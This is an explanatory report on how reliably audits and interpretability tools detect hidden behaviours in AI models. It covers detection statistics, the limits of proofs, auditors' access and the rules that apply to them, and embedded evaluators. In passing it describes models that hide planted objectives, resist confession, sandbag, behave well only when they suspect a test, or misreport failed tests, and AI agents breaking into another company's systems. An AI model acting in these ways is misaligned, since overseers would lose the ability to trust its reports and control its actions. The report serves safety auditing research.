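Suppose that, before an audit, there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour. Call this chance p, and let d be the detection rate, the chance that the audit finds the behaviour if the model has it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

chance of the behaviour after a clean audit = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

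AuditBench, the set of 56 models with planted behaviours, gives some values for d. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the average success rate across tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models and 51.3% on the easiest, where the best tool reached 86.6%.

If 100 out of 1,000 models have the behaviour, audits with a detection rate of 51.3% catch about 51 of them and miss about 49. The audits also find nothing in the other 900 models, so about 49 of the 949 models that pass, or 5.1%, have the behaviour.

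| Detection rate | Chance after a clean audit, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 43.8% |
| 51.3% | 0.5% | 5.1% | 32.8% |
| 86.6% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 11.8% |

At the lowest detection rate, a clean audit barely reduces the probability that the model has the hidden behaviour. To reduce that probability from 10% to 0.1%, the audit would have to detect the behaviour 99.1% of the time when it is present. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability, which is a guess because nobody knows how often frontier models have hidden behaviours.

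### Why even these figures flatter the audit

Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, and the agent was instructed to find one. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and may stop looking sooner.

The agent had ten guesses, so a miss meant that all ten were wrong, not that the agent had reported finding no problem. An agent allowed only one guess would presumably succeed less often.

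AuditBench did not score false alarms either, and they weaken both possible results of an audit. If f is the chance that the audit raises an alarm about a model without the behaviour, the formula becomes

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If p is 10%, d is 51.3% and the false-alarm rate f is 30% (an invented figure), a model that passes the audit has a 7.2% chance of having the behaviour, compared with 5.1% if there were no false alarms. An alarm would be correct only 16% of the time. If f were as high as d, the audit would provide no information, because models with and without the behaviour would pass equally often. This is a practical concern, since the blue team raised false alarms in the sandbagging game.

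Detection rates also differ widely between behaviours, which an average doesn't show. Using chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. If each behaviour initially had a 10% chance of being present, a clean audit would lower that chance to 0.7% for the animal welfare concern, but only to 7.5% for the deference.

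Repeating the audit would help if each run had an independent chance of success. If that chance were 22.2%, ten clean runs would lower the probability that the model has an unsafe behaviour from 10% to 0.9%. But a tool that always finds about a fifth of such behaviours and never finds the rest could have the same average success rate. With that tool, the last nine runs would add no information.

Most importantly, nobody knows how often audits detect behaviour that arises in ordinary training, which may be harder to find than planted behaviour. Activation oracles had a detection rate of 10.8% on the most realistic models of Szablewski and colleagues. At that rate, an audit that found nothing would lower the estimated chance that a model has the behaviour only from 10% to 9.0%.

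### A reliable diagnostic or one signal among several?

Better tools could raise the detection rate, but the people who build them disagree about how much. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he hopes for the equivalent of a brain scan, which would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He argues that a model's outputs are an unreliable guide to whether it is deceptive, much as you can't identify a terrorist by asking people whether they are one. He set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027, and would bet strongly that interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic within five to ten years.

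He acknowledged that there was a long way to go. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case at most about 3% had been found. Even a tool that detected most problems would leave a good deal of doubt. If it detected 90% of them, a clean scan would reduce an estimated 10% chance of a problem to 1.1%.

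A month later, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He writes that he once believed interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks this argument depends on judging output tests by a stricter standard than interpretability, whose best tools also make errors. He expects that, without a breakthrough, neither approach will be highly reliable against AI far more capable than people. He loosely defines "highly reliable" as perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

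Readers of his essay debated how much of a model researchers would have to understand to prove that it contains no deception. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part. Another replied that explanations so far accounted for at most about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they addressed. A further objection was that a reconstruction made of understandable pieces, such as an SAE's, might still carry unwanted information in the exact strengths of its features.

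Nanda still wants interpretability in a portfolio of imperfect methods, where it could add what he calls a "de-correlated signal". The black-box methods he suggests include having another model read the chain of thought, editing that reasoning so that the model believes it has ruled out being tested, and questioning many copies of a model separately to look for inconsistencies. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described himself as a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that by December his team had given up trying to understand models completely and was choosing work that it could test on current models.

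Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles suggest. Amodei also wants to use interpretability alongside other methods, and "most problems" is a much less demanding standard than 99.9%. They differ over whether interpretability could become reliable enough to be the main evidence in a safety case. The results so far support Nanda's caution, since even the agents that used an NLA to look for a hidden objective failed in most runs. But those results concern current tools, and Amodei's bet was about the next five to ten years.

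### Do the methods fail independently?

Combining audit methods helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that three methods each detect half of all hidden behaviours. If they fail independently, all three miss a behaviour 12.5% of the time, and three clean results reduce the estimated chance that a model has a hidden behaviour from 10% to 1.4%. If they all miss the same behaviours, three clean results reduce it only to 5.3%, the same as one clean result would.

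Methods that work in completely different ways can still miss the same behaviours, because some behaviours are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all behaviours are easy to find and half are hard, and each of two methods independently finds an easy one 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. Then 1% of the easy behaviours and 81% of the hard ones escape both methods, or 41% of all behaviours. That is more than the 25% one would calculate from each method's average detection rate of 50%.

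In AuditBench, agents that could read transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing program, identified deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that could only chat. They did worse at identifying concern for animal welfare, with 37 compared with 60. The two approaches tend to miss different behaviors, so an auditor who ran them separately and combined the findings would probably miss less. Giving both tools to one agent was not a good substitute. The agents with Petri's transcripts could also chat, but their overall success rate was lower than that of agents that could only chat.

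There is less reason to count the white-box tools as separate signals. None of them helped the agent discover that a model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. A black-box method, sampling the user's side of the conversation with generated prompts, revealed this in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. One likely reason is that the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle all read activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts involved a user from Anthropic, all three tools may have had little to find.

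On the hardest models, both black-box and white-box tools lost nearly all their advantage over chat. This suggests a common cause, probably that the models were trained not to confess, but averages cannot show whether the tools missed the same models. Sheshadri and colleagues published results for each tool on each model, which could be used to make a first estimate of how often the tools missed the same ones.

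Evaluation awareness could also cause behavioural tests and white-box tools to miss the same problem. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its outputs look safe, and its activations during that test may contain no sign of the bad behaviour either. A white-box tool would then help only if it detected the suspicion itself. The two methods can also become less independent over time because, as Amodei warns, optimising a model against a monitor can degrade the monitor.

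For these reasons, an auditor shouldn't multiply the miss rates of several methods and report the product. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends reporting different kinds of evidence separately instead of merging them into one safety score. It also recommends validating indicators based on model internals before using them as safety metrics. For an audit that finds nothing, following this advice would mean stating what each method looked for and how often it had found similar behaviour in models known to have it.

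### Guarantees from proofs

A mathematical proof could replace these estimates with a guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how an explanation can help produce such a proof. They trained 151 tiny models to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention layer, no multi-layer perceptron, and activations of only 32 numbers. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

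The simplest proof runs a model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, to get its exact accuracy, but no one could do this for a language model. Gross and colleagues therefore worked out how their models compute the answer. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. A program can check these facts in the weights and calculate a minimum accuracy, assuming the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

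| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first, but it doesn't rule out the model being wrong on nearly 5% of inputs. An auditor worried about a rare trigger would need a much tighter guarantee.

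Auditors usually can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, but this approach doesn't require them to trust it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes the model's weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. If the explanation is unfaithful, the bound is weaker but still true.

The main obstacle is that worst-case errors grow from layer to layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) bounds the error after each layer by

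error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two activations. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error from one layer. The real errors may mostly cancel out, but a proof cannot assume that they do.

That paper, from June 2026, tried to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every model. It applied a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once, to a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The method gave a meaningful bound for a single multi-layer perceptron but not for the whole model, and the paper calls it "not yet practically applicable to large models". In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reported that proofs based on explanations and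 formal verification of circuits both still worked only on small models.

Researchers have extended proofs to larger models by proving narrower claims. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verified how closely SAEs and similar tools match the model they describe, mostly for GPT-2 but also for models with 1 to 2 billion weights. For a given sentence, they consider a continuous range of activations around those that its paraphrases produce. A verifier then calculates, one layer at a time, an upper limit on the tool's error anywhere in that range. Ladner and Althoff have not yet been able to combine these limits into a guarantee for a whole model.

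Their experiments also give a reason to distrust an audit that finds nothing. In one example, an SAE's strongest features on a request about growing a pathogen culture indicated danger. After a slight rewording, the strongest features concerned workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. For GPT-2's SAE, replacing one word with a synonym could change about 9 of the 20 strongest features, averaged over the layers. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of such replacements.

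Ladner and Althoff then retrained one GPT-2 SAE, adding the verifier's error limit to the training goal. The limit fell by about 90%, but they could prove that only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features would survive a paraphrase. They also note that even a perfectly faithful tool would not help if it lacked a feature for the unsafe concept.

Other recent guarantees are similarly narrow. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about a model's attention from one input to a bounded neighbourhood around it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks claims about small circuits with a solver, a program that either proves a logical claim or finds a counterexample. Its scope explicitly excludes verifying arbitrary language models from end to end.

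A "certificate" can also guarantee less than readers might expect. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) issues certificates for parts of models with up to 3 billion weights, but they cover only the prompts tested, in one case just two. The experiments also copied the model's weights directly into the simplified version, so a close match was expected. Andric says the certificates are not guarantees for all inputs, so citing one in a safety case as proof that a model has no hidden behaviour would be a misuse.

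Even a method that worked on frontier models would need an exact statement to prove. Gross and colleagues' approach can in principle handle any aspect of performance that someone can specify formally. "The report matches the tool's log" is a promising candidate because a program can compare the two, but nobody has a comparable definition of "the model does not deceive its users".

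## What can outside auditors see, and what do the rules ask of them?

A developer can check an explanation by changing an activation or searching the training data. An outside auditor can do this only with the developer's permission, so the terms of access determine which explanations the auditor can test rather than take on trust.

### Access levels and the tools they allow

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) ranks auditors' access in five levels, building on work by Casper and colleagues. The lowest is black-box access. The next adds documents, such as system cards and summaries of the training data. Grey-box access adds activations and gradients, usually under a confidentiality agreement or on secure computers. At the fourth level, auditors also get the full weights, the training data and details of the training process.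 The fifth is for state bodies with legal powers of inspection, as in China.

Explanation tools require some finer distinctions. A developer might let an auditor read activations but not change them, or hand over the weights but not the training data. For the invented coding assistant, each kind of access would allow different tests:

| The auditor can use | Explanation tools | A question the auditor could answer |
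|---|---|---|
| Queries | Counterfactual tests, the model's stated reasons | Do the misreports stop without the instruction to "keep updates positive"? |
| Training data | Searches for examples that taught the behaviour | Did training reward cheerful reports? |
| Recorded activations | Probes and SAEs, or an NLA or activation oracle if the developer supplies one | Do the activations carry the information "some tests failed"? |
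| Changes to activations | Steering, patching, tests of edited NLA descriptions | Does altering that information change the report? |
| Weights | Attribution graphs, the Jacobian lens, new NLAs, fine-tuning to expose hidden behaviour | Which features contributed to one false report? |

Access to a model's weights does not make up for a lack of access to its training data. An auditor with only the weights of Claude Opus 4.6 could not have confirmed that faulty training examples caused its replies in Russian.

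### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to set out how much access an auditor should have. The levels indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Access to the model | Duration and cost | What auditors still take on trust |
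|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with chain of thought and token scores | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable | Months; $1 million or more | That their samples are representative and the company is not deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, plus training data | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring systems work as intended |
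| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus inspections of hardware and facilities | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They don't recommend more, mainly because the higher levels are not yet practical. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, partly because auditors cannot yet reliably track how a company uses its computing power. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if large investments began soon. They also argue that less demanding audits may be enough where a mistake would do less harm.

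At AAL-1, auditors receive no activations, so they cannot use probes, SAEs or NLAs. At AAL-2, they use the model's internals to investigate sandbagging and other hard-to-detect behaviour. AAL-3 calls for "comprehensive interpretability research".

But the levels mostly measure how well an audit would withstand mistakes or deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues accept that even at AAL-3, the best alignment techniques may have unknown weaknesses. An auditor with full access to an honest company would still not know whether an NLA's claim about a model's motive was true, so a high assurance level is weak evidence that such explanations are accurate.

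Wider access helps auditors determine which version of a model an explanation applies to. Developers run many versions of a model, with different safeguards and tools, and an audit can be right about one version but misleading about the others. A feature found in one version may have changed in the next. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examined is the one the company has released, for instance by comparing the two models' statistical signatures.

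### What counts as evidence under current rules

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now expect proof of properties that behavioural tests cannot verify, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that has none. Supporters of behavioural testing reply that aviation and medicine also manage with test results and safety cases. Seth and Sankarapu accept this argument for narrow claims, such as a limit on bias, but point out that engineers know much more about how aircraft fail than about how AI models fail.

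To measure the shortfall, which they call the audit gap, they examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each one, they compared the access that the accepted evidence assumes with the access that independent evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024–2025. They rated a rule green if evaluators already had enough access, amber if better access arrangements could close the gap, and red if evaluators did not have the necessary access at any scale. Three rules are red and sixteen are amber. Singapore's testing framework is partly green because it covers narrow claims that outsiders can test, and a United Nations resolution has no rating.

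Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. According to Seth and Sankarapu, it accepts behavioural tests and documents as evidence, while the accompanying code of practice accepts behavioural tests. Neither requires an explanation of the model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu rate both rules amber.

California's SB-53 requires a transparency report on catastrophic risks and prompt reports of critical incidents. It does not require an outside audit before release. Seth and Sankarapu rate the law red. An earlier California bill, SB-1047, would have required third-party safety assessments, but the governor vetoed it.

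Article 14 of the EU Act comes closest to requiring explanations. Under it, human overseers must be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but the article sets no standard of accuracy and names no method. Seth and Sankarapu think a picture of which words the model attended to would technically satisfy it. If so, a developer could comply with an explanation that is plausible but not faithful.

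These ratings depend heavily on judgement. Article 55 is rated amber and SB-53 red, although both accept the same kinds of evidence. By the paper's definition, SB-53 should have only a small gap, because a company's tests and documents require little access. The red rating reflects what it would take to verify the claims in those documents. Seth and Sankarapu also checked only four of the 21 rules against the original legal texts, including Article 55 and SB-53 but not the code of practice. Their inventory ends in early 2026, so it leaves out later laws and the White House accord of September.

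That accord is voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. A company could keep either promise with behavioural tests and documents alone.

### A proposal to add internal evidence

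Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which developers also submit evidence from inside the model. A developer would claim that its model reliably does something specific, such as refusing detailed help with bioweapons, and would support the claim with three results:

- a probe that detects from the activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal, with a score of at least 0.95 on new examples
- an experiment that identifies components whose removal sharply reduces refusals
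- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training and not before

An outside verifier would repeat all three in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where a program can use the weights without revealing them. The verifier would publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the results. The suggested computing budget, about one day on one H100 chip, is enough for probes but far too little to train an NLA.

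Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that this could replace one kind of weak evidence with another. A probe may score well, and removing a component may change the behaviour as predicted, even if the developer has misunderstood what makes the model refuse. An official certificate would then give a wrong explanation more authority. They reply that agreement between three kinds of evidence is more convincing than any one kind alone. If the pilot fails, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

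The reply works only if the three results can go wrong independently. If all the dangerous prompts in the test were also unusually formal, the probe, the removal experiment and the comparison could all pick up formality instead of danger. The required score doesn't guarantee reliability either, because it is based on an earlier deception probe that scored 0.96–0.999, and the deception probe in the sandbagging game was far less reliable.

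The pilot also excludes the claims that motivated it, because it accepts only claims with a measurable outcome. "This model has no hidden objective" would not qualify. Refusals are measurable, but outsiders can already test them by sending the model requests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have promised outsiders more access than these rules require. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, pledged to do the same.

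In October Anthropic gave this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

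METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The last exclusion could matter a great deal for explanations, because researchers need to know at least how the layers are arranged to place a probe or train an SAE. Without this knowledge, METR might have to depend on Anthropic's tools or work mainly from transcripts, documents and interviews.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. METR plans to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement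 learning run, using model checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records.

Only the fourth assessor, Goodfire, has the stated task of analysing the models' internals. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to internal debugging than to an independent audit.

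Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

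Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly what limited its work. For example, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal and how it affects the audit's conclusions. This is especially useful when an audit finds nothing, because readers can see where the auditors could not look.

Outside findings about the internals of frontier models were uncommon before these programmes began. In May, Seth and Sankarapu reviewed the work of the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, another safety organisation. Although the Institute had grey-box access to some models, the four groups published mostly behavioural evidence, and their reports typically lacked probe or circuit results that others could reproduce. Goodfire's publications could begin to change this if OpenAI allows them to include enough detail.

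### Secrecy, borrowed tools and repeatable results

Information that a company regards as a trade secret may be important for judging a model's risks, and Reuters reports that this has led to disputes and redactions. Explanations are likely to make the problem worse, because an auditor might need to name the layer, describe the tool and quote training examples to convince other researchers, and a developer may want to keep all of these secret.

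METR has tried to limit the damage that redactions do to a report's credibility. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The report states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Readers who trust METR therefore don't have to guess how much the missing passages matter.

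Technology could also reduce the conflict between secrecy and access. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which secure enclaves protected both sides' information, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and limited patching can already run in enclaves on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that full patching on models with more than 405 billion would slow the computers down too much.

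Even auditors who are allowed to record activations will often need the developer's tools, because few could afford to build an NLA for a frontier model. The developer will already have chosen the layer, the training data and when to stop training, and could unintentionally hide a problem through these choices. With Haiku 3.5, for example, whether an NLA revealed the hidden objective depended on the layer.

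An auditor could check a borrowed tool by planting behaviours in some copies of the model, leaving other copies unaltered, and having the developer's staff run the tool without knowing which is which. This would give the auditor an independent estimate of how often the tool misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The developer would have to let the auditor fine-tune its model. The estimate would apply only partly to behaviours that nobody planted.

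Auditors also need time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days investigating on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers described the agents' output as often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

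Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for claims about model internals to be falsifiable and reproducible. Repeating a developer's analysis with the developer's own code, as in the pilot that Seth and Sankarapu propose, would detect invented or careless results. It would not detect a probe that measures the length of a log instead of test failures, because rerunning the code would reproduce the error. Seth and Sankarapu also warn that a developer could train a model to give the expected probe result even if the mechanism behind it did nothing for safety.

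Auditors can avoid some of these problems by turning an internal finding into a prediction about behaviour. Suppose an auditor concludes from the coding assistant's activations that the instruction to be positive causes most of its misreports. In the public report, the auditor could leave out the layer and the tool, and predict that deleting the instruction will cut misreports on a published set of logs by at least half. Anyone who can query the same version of the assistant with and without the instruction could test this. A claim that the assistant privately regards its reports as dishonest is much harder to turn into a prediction, since it may not imply any difference that an outsider could measure.
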